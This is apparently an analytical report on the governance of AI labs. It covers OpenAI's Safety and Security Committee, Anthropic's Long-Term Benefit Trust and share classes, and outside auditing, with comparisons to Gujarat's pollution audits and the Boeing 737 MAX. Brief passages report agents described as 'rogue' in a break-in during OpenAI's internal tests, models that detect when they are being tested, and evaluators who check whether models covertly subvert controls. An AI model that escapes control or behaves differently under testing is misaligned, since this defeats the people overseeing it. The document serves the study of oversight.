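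The incident also points to a possible gap in the veto. The committee's clearest power under the agreements is to halt a release, but the model mainly responsible for the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee also oversees the safety of model development, and its approval right could be read to cover dangerous internal tests, but outsiders can't be sure because OpenAI hasn't published the contract. If a dominant project doesn't release its best models, a veto that applied only to releases would miss much of the danger.

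After the incident, OpenAI paused some training and delayed its next major model, Astra, at what it called significant cost. That is better evidence of restraint than a routine delay, although OpenAI hasn't said whether the committee ordered the pause or the delay. OpenAI released Astra in early September after warning that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. According to Dmytro Syzov's Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report (2026), the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably agreed to this one. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

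In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list inquiries by other overseers: a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions. The dates above support that warning, since people chose to let the tests continue in June and to resume them in July. California's attorney general, one of the investigators, can also ask a court to enforce the 2025 agreement.

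### Overlapping boards, missing staff and an undefined scope

Critics of the 2025 arrangement object most to who sits on the boards. When the coalition Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in early September 2026, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. By the coalition's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models, and two directors appointed in July lead banks that are OpenAI customers. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

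The agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, Paul Christiano joined that board and the SSC. While working at OpenAI, Christiano helped develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. He left in 2021 and founded an AI alignment research centre. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of the company, concedes that his appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum, because nine of the eleven nonprofit directors still sit on both boards.

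Christiano may matter more on the committee than on the board. When Kolter became chair in 2024, the other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, all of whom now serve on both boards. If all three are still members, Kolter and Christiano have two votes out of five. But a member who can judge OpenAI's technical claims makes the committee less dependent on managers' explanations, and one who is worried about the risks may be more willing to vote for an expensive delay. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and said joining did not mean he endorsed the company's safety practices.

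The committee also needs staff to investigate between meetings. The PBC must supply the nonprofit with staff and resources free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any employee dedicated to overseeing the PBC, and the committee's members are part-time. Taylor testified at the trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description fits the nonprofit's hiring so far, but it leaves out the oversight that OpenAI promised the two states.

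The committee has no staff of its own, so it relies on OpenAI's safety researchers to tell it what is wrong. Some of those channels may be weakening. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, but the committee depends so much on staff that it has good reason to find out whether they are right.

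Outsiders can't easily check the rest. Not For Private Gain reviewed 20 commitments in the agreements and judged OpenAI compliant with five. It marked eight as "presumed compliant" because nothing public suggested a breach. It marked three as potentially breached, including the mission-only duty and the provision of resources. It also asked whether the committee's contractual rights would survive OpenAI's planned sale of shares to the public.

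The PBC must report publicly at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, so its first report was due around late October 2026. OpenAI had published none by early September, and it is unclear whether it has since. Not For Private Gain calls for the report to include three things the agreements don't require: a definition of a "safety and security" decision, a list of the occasions when the committee delayed or halted a release, and an account of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face break-in.

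## Does a trust that appoints the directors restrain Anthropic?

OpenAI's committee has a say over particular releases. Anthropic instead lets a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), elect four of its seven directors. How much this restrains Anthropic depends on what those directors are willing to do and who can overrule the trust.

### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, at the end of a fundraising round, by creating a class of shares that only the trust could hold. These Class T shares exist to let the trust elect directors, and they now carry no claim on profits. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explained the design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They had worked on it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so they know the mechanics well but aren't neutral judges of its merits.

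The LTBT is legally a purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust, which Delaware law permits, serves an aim. The LTBT's aim matches Anthropic's, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Someone still has to be able to enforce that aim in court, and the trust agreement gives that right to Anthropic, the company the trustees oversee, and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough.

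The trust has five seats. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and serving trustees have since chosen new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. The designers wanted trustees to re-evaluate one another often, but short terms could also let a majority quickly drop an awkward colleague. Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, so they don't have the conflict of interest that OpenAI's employees faced in 2023.

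Management has some influence over appointments. Under the original design, the trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about new trustees. They must also tell the board's nominating committee in advance whom they plan to appoint, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. One member of that committee is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. The Nasdaq stock exchange normally expects companies to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board. The trust's power therefore allowed Anthropic to put a founder on the committee.

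The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Neither example covers an ordinary product launch or a new use of a model inside the company.

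### A majority that lasted a few weeks

At first the trust could elect one of five directors. The designers planned for that number to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The board later grew to seven.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic creates the trust. |
| February 2026 | The trust gains the right to elect four of seven directors. |
| 14 April 2026 | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its appointees now form a majority. |
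| May 2026 | Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, resigns. |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic publishes the prospectus for its stock-market listing. |
| 19 November 2026 | Its shares start trading. |

The trust's appointees became a majority of the board before September 2027, the promised deadline according to Kingston, a business ethics professor. But Kreps's resignation left them with three of the six occupied seats, and loops found that the trust still hadn't filled the vacancy on 7 October. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest.

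### Who votes on what after the listing

Anthropic needed a new share structure before it could sell stock to the public. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to give its founders collective control of most corporate votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus published in October, set out five classes of shares.

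| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes most of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |
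| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Only Classes A and N carry a share of the profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, and that another 846.8 million shares amounted to about 5% of the company, which implies that the founders together owned roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Class F nevertheless gives them a majority of the general vote. They would keep that majority after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has pledged to do, and issuing more stock can't dilute it.

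The general vote decides most shareholder questions and elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Before the listing, investors with preferred shares elected one of those three. Now the founders can elect all three if they agree. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Founder control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the company that holds the share, so at least five would have to leave. The board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to replace the directors. The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders would largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stayed, and that the trust would run it after that.

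Anthropic had sold about 1.1 billion shares at $83 each when the share sale closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The buyers have little say. Amazon and Google own far more, 14.6% and 13.4% of the company by Zinner's figures, but their Class N shares carry no general vote.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The trust's designers worried about trustees as well as executives. Five people who choose their own successors could become careless or eccentric, and nobody could vote them out. The original design therefore allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues called "a kind of failsafe". The required supermajority would grow over time, as Anthropic's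 technology became more powerful.

Longterm Wiki's reference page *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the thresholds in the old certificate. One route required 75% of the voting power until November 2024, when the general threshold rose to 85%. After that, an alternative route required 75% of the founders' voting stock, among other conditions. In the version Anthropic amended in September 2026, the writer loops found a way to convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent. Loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust against its will had to be in the trust agreement.

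These rules all predate the listing and don't describe the present structure, in which Class F has most of the general vote and employees have a class of their own. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

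This changes the main criticism of the trust. Before the listing, critics feared that investors would abolish the trust if it became expensive. They pointed out that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. The law professor Jesse Fried also pointed to investors' power to end the trust. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that rated Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's, although Anthropic's had not removed the tension between mission and profit. The key difference was that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust.

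That power protects investors from bad trustees, but it also limits what good trustees can do. Suppose the trust's directors halted a model worth $50 billion a year because they thought it dangerous. If investors who thought the danger exaggerated removed the trust, they would believe the failsafe had worked as intended, while people who shared the directors' view would believe they had lost the check just when they needed it. A high threshold for removal protects the trust only if enough stockholders are willing to lose money.

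Since the listing, outside investors have been much less able to act alone, because they hold a minority of the general vote. The founders' position has become stronger, and two of them are Anthropic's chief executive and president, the people a board majority would most need to restrain. Requiring the employees' support gives the trust some protection, because staff who thought a model dangerous could refuse to help override the trust. The requirement would work best in a dispute that staff understood and cared about. But most of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's employees might do the same, especially if management could describe the dispute as outsiders threatening the company.

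Outsiders also lack some of the documents they would need to judge this. On 22 October, four days before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Earlier that month, loops had called on Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the certificate implied the trust had signed. Such a voting agreement could commit the trust to electing particular directors, which would make its choices less independent even if nobody ever tried to abolish the trust.

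The company's public benefit provisions are a partial safeguard if the trust loses its share. Reuters reported that the directors would still have to follow them even if someone without a commitment to the mission gained control of Class T. But the provisions only require directors to balance the mission against other interests, and the new holder could choose directors who struck that balance differently.

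### Choosing directors is different from vetoing a release

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that Anthropic, in its prospectus, denied that the trust or its trustees have any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *The Wall Street Journal*, by contrast, described the trust as able to block important company decisions. If management or strategy includes decisions about models, the trustees cannot directly veto a release. They could still block one indirectly by electing directors who would vote against it.

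The board is in a stronger position, because a majority of directors would not need a special veto clause to order the company to delay a model. In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold seats that the trust fills, so its appointees are well placed to hear about dangers. OpenAI's committee can halt a release on its own, but public descriptions of Anthropic's committee don't mention that power.

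Anthropic's directors also have more legal room than OpenAI's to approve a release. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, but Anthropic's must also weigh stockholders' returns and the interests of people the company affects. An Anthropic director could take a real danger seriously and still conclude that the commercial cost of waiting was too high. The trustees have a similar duty to combine profit with the mission.

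Suppose the trust wants to stop a release, and each of its four directors has an independent 80% chance of voting to stop it. If the founders' three directors all vote for the release, all four of the trust's directors must vote against it, and the chance of that is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If one of the founders' directors also votes to stop it, only three of the trust's four are needed, and the chance doubles to about 82%.

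One of the trust's seats was empty from May until at least October. With that seat empty and without an ally, the trust's side could do no better than a three–three tie. Under the rules before the listing, a chief executive who wanted the release could have broken the tie, so the chance of stopping it would have been zero. With one ally, it would have been 0.8³, or about 51%. These percentages are illustrative, but a single vacancy could have left the trust unable to win a contested vote.

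Even with every seat filled, the trust may not fully control all four of its board seats. According to Zinner, one of them has an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the trust can withhold that approval, the trust can be sure of filling only three by itself.

The trust could also remove directors who refused to stop a dangerous release and appoint others, which gives its appointees a reason to listen to it. But replacing a director takes time, and the model might already be in use before the new director arrived, so the power to appoint is better suited to a lasting disagreement about how Anthropic should behave than to an emergency.

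A confrontation could also repeat the events at OpenAI. If the trust's directors fired the chief executive, the other founders would still control the Class F share, and the staff might be loyal to them. To expect their decision to last, the directors would need evidence they could show employees, and probably support from some of the founders.

### Evidence of influence so far

The trustees reportedly advised Anthropic on its limited release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. If so, they had a voice in a major safety decision, but this doesn't show that they changed the outcome, because managers may already have favoured a limited release. A clearer sign of influence would be a decision that the directors appointed by the trust imposed despite management's opposition.

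Anthropic also lets the trustees address the public in a commentary at the end of its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series. They could use it to disagree with management, which would give employees and regulators information they otherwise wouldn't have. But a yearly commentary in the company's own report is a poor way to warn of an urgent problem.

The trust's membership has been less stable than its purpose requires. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. By August he had left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). That left two of the trust's five seats vacant. The trust filled one in October by appointing Chris Stubbs, and the other was still vacant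 when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

Cuéllar's move shows that a trustee can go straight from overseeing Anthropic to working for it, though it doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected any decision. As with auditors, that prospect could give trustees a reason to stay silent even if nobody offered a job in advance. The ban on holding equity doesn't prevent this. Requiring trustees to wait several years before accepting a paid position would fix this, but would make some good candidates harder to recruit.

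The current trustees also depend on others for technical judgement. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Stubbs is an astrophysicist who has advised the US government on defence and technology. None of them made a career in AI safety, although Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it among the trustees' fields of expertise. Mowshowitz described the trust as a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

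That choice would matter less if the trustees had independent technical advice. Without it, they would find it harder to recognise a misleading test of a new model than a conflict of interest or a badly run investigation. Their real authority would then fall short of their formal authority even before a vote, because managers would know which risks were worth reporting and the trustees might not know what to ask.

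Financial pressure will test the directors' willingness to act. Zinner put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Rijo (2026), drawing on the exhibits to the October prospectus, reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Delaying a profitable model for long could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to pay for the computing power it has already ordered. Suppliers with non-voting shares may still have influence through their contracts, although Zinner cautioned that having those rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to pressure the company.

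Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus understated how much Anthropic would give up for safety, and read it as ruling out a slowdown unless rivals joined. A company selling shares has reason to reassure investors, so the prospectus isn't a reliable guide to how its directors would behave in a crisis. A dominant project would also have no close rivals to wait for, so its directors would have one less reason to refuse a pause, and the trust would have a stronger case for replacing any who refused.

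## Can outside auditors see enough and stay independent?

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee both rely on managers for much of what they know about new models. An outside auditor could give them a second source. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines the job as using deep access to non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against standards. In January 2026, most outside assessments fell well short of that. Assessors usually worked from public information and products. When a developer showed them more, it could heavily influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what they published.

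### What would an audit cover?

An audit could examine at least five things, and each needs different access.

| Subject | Main question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| A model | What can it do, and does it behave as its developer intends? | The public interface at least; for deeper tests, versions without safeguards, the model's written-out reasoning and its weights |
| Safeguards | Do the filters and monitors work, and do they cover every use? | Source code, monitoring records and permission to attack the safeguards |
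| Internal deployment | Who uses unreleased models, and for what? | Usage logs, lists of permissions and staff interviews |
| Compute use | Has the project declared all its large training runs? | Data-centre records |
| Board decisions | What did directors know, and did managers obey them? | Board papers, minutes and interviews |

Testing a model through its public interface can reveal a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because the developer's safeguards may be hiding it. An auditor with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or study its internal workings. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty would also want the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Even complete access to one model wouldn't reveal a second, undisclosed one, so the auditor would need the compute records to find it.

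Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. Some of the worst risks arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before release. Many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every use. And models may detect that they are being tested. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, was trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's internal tests, supports it.

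A yearly audit alone might miss several generations of models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a single US government project whose technical teams would report on a regular schedule, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed one of a list of capabilities. An outside auditor could use the same triggers.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor?

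Access is of little use if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. Suppose a selfish auditor discovers a serious breach at its only client. If it reports the breach, the client drops it with probability *q*. If it hides the breach, someone exposes the lie with probability *b*, and the auditor loses its licence. It loses the same future income either way, so honesty pays only if

*q* < *b*.

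If the client is 80% likely to drop an honest auditor, someone would have to catch more than 80% of lies to keep the auditor honest. That chance may be close to zero if a public body appoints the auditor for a fixed term, and occasional checks are then enough. Real auditors also care about their reputations and consciences, but few regulators would want to depend on that alone.

The Indian state of Gujarat shows what can happen when companies choose their own auditors. Since 1996 it has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, but the scheme was otherwise strict on paper. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could strike off auditors who cheated.

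*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, and most of the plants made textiles. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

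The researchers and the regulator then ran an experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
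- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the pipes and chimneys.

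| Share of pollution readings (approximate) | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. A regulator who believed a report that a reading was within the limit would have been wrong at least a third of the time under the old system, and at least about 8% of the time under the new one. The old auditors also made their false readings hard to notice by reporting values just below the limit. For one air pollutant, 73% of their readings fell in that range, compared with only 19% of the back-checks.

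Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most. They had good reason to, because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants in the sample.

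Duflo and colleagues introduced all their reforms at once, so they couldn't measure how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on each other. A plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no back-checks, and auditors could still win work by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

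Several parts of the Gujarat scheme could work for AI. A public body could assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy on developers and have a second team repeat some of their tests. Random assignment would work even with a single AI project, as long as there were several qualified auditors. Two other conditions would be harder to meet. Gujarat had legal limits for each pollutant and standard instruments to measure it, while nobody has a standard measure of the risk that a model will escape control. Gujarat's regulator could also cut off a plant's electricity without harming itself, but a government that relies on a dominant AI project may not be able to penalize it without harming itself.

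### How did Boeing come to certify its own aircraft?

In American aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify every new aircraft design, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, and the law lets it delegate. From 2009 Boeing ran a unit of employees who could confirm on the FAA's behalf that a design met the rules. Boeing selected, paid and managed them. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45 staff.

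The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the company developed the 737 MAX. The US transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first and 79 of 91 by late 2016. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

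An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the documents it submitted didn't explain the change and its effects clearly in one place. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. It found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39% of those who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own specialists on other safety questions.

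The FAA could legally have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it lacked the information it needed to make that decision, and the people best placed to supply it worked for Boeing. Prosecutors later accused two Boeing pilots of misleading the FAA about MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each member of a manufacturer's unit and assigns them advisers from its own staff. Members can speak to the FAA directly, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it delegates their certification. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them,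 because managers could still affect members' pay and their ranking for lay-offs.

There are serious arguments for delegation. The FAA's acting head told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. American airlines also had an excellent safety record under the system, which makes it hard to argue that inspectors must never use a company's own experts. But that record came from decades of flights with similar aircraft, and new software exposed the weakness in delegation. A dominant AI project would constantly produce new and poorly understood systems.

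### What can public inspectors demand?

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers over AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider, and it can evaluate a model if the documents don't establish whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, such as large-scale harm to public safety. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses access. Some American proposals would also let the government block a model.

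With these powers, the Commission could separate an auditor from its client much as the Gujarat experiment did. It could choose the evaluator and read the findings, and the developer couldn't end the inspection by cancelling a contract. The main gap is models that stay inside the company. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a dominant project might keep its strongest model beyond the Commission's reach by never selling it. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers should have outsiders evaluate their riskiest models unless they search and can't find anyone qualified.

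Government testing institutes have more expertise but less authority. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested both companies' models. According to OpenAI, the American testers found two flaws in its ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But this access depended on agreements that the companies could decline to renew.

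### Which laboratories have let evaluators in?

Private evaluators gained more access to AI companies in 2026, mainly METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are. In October 2025, METR had reviewed Anthropic's case that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage, using unredacted drafts and extra evidence that METR requested. In a month-long exercise in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

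In September, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic was also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced assessments by four organisations.

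| Developer | Evaluator | Work and access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with employee-like access to internal tools | Anthropic can redact some sensitive information but can't veto the conclusions |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert controls during training, tests and internal use | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; restrictions on talking to staff |
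| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of its monitors is planned | Covers the chosen run, within agreed access |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies models' internal workings during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

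OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told MPR News (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the company had fallen short of its pledge but had chosen credible partners without being forced to.

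The terms contain some real protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can publish which access requests OpenAI refused and take disputes directly to the Safety and Security Committee. The committee will also receive all of Transluce's findings unredacted, so it should depend less on OpenAI's staff.

Readers still need a way to compare one audit with another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that would show what a reader must assume to trust an audit's conclusions. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to try to verify or disprove. A scale or a list of claims doesn't give the evaluator any power,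 and Apollo Research concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies ignore them when making decisions.

### Can an evaluator publish what it learns?

Secrecy became a bigger problem as METR's access to Anthropic improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes saw only Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under earlier terms. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers.

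Two reviews on different subjects don't establish a rule, but the trade-off makes sense, because an evaluator that sees more secrets has more that it can't repeat. METR was still allowed to tell readers that the redactions were important, and it listed what they covered, so readers could see how much they had to take on trust.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so evaluators are more useful when they produce new evidence. Publishing it also lets other scientists judge the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. But some details would help thieves or people who want to misuse a model. A regulator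 or a board committee could read those in full while the public gets a redacted version.

A dominant project would have a weaker commercial argument for redactions, since no close rival could use the information to overtake it. It could still argue that foreign spies might use the information, and sometimes it would be right. Someone outside the project would therefore need the final say on what to redact.

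### How independent are today's evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify it. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

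METR's published work is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. But both times METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. Neither review shows how METR would act, or how Anthropic would respond, if METR concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

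Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. A company can end its arrangement with an honest evaluator after a bad report. For now, the evaluator could work elsewhere, and the company would have to explain itself to customers who could switch to a competitor. If one project were far ahead, an evaluator that lost access to it would have little left to evaluate. Refusing payment doesn't remove this dependence. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during its six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

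Gujarat's auditors lied even though each team could audit up to 15 plants a year and so didn't have to depend on any one plant for most of its income. An auditor with only one client would be under more pressure. Giving auditors a legal right of access and having a public body choose them would remove much of that pressure.

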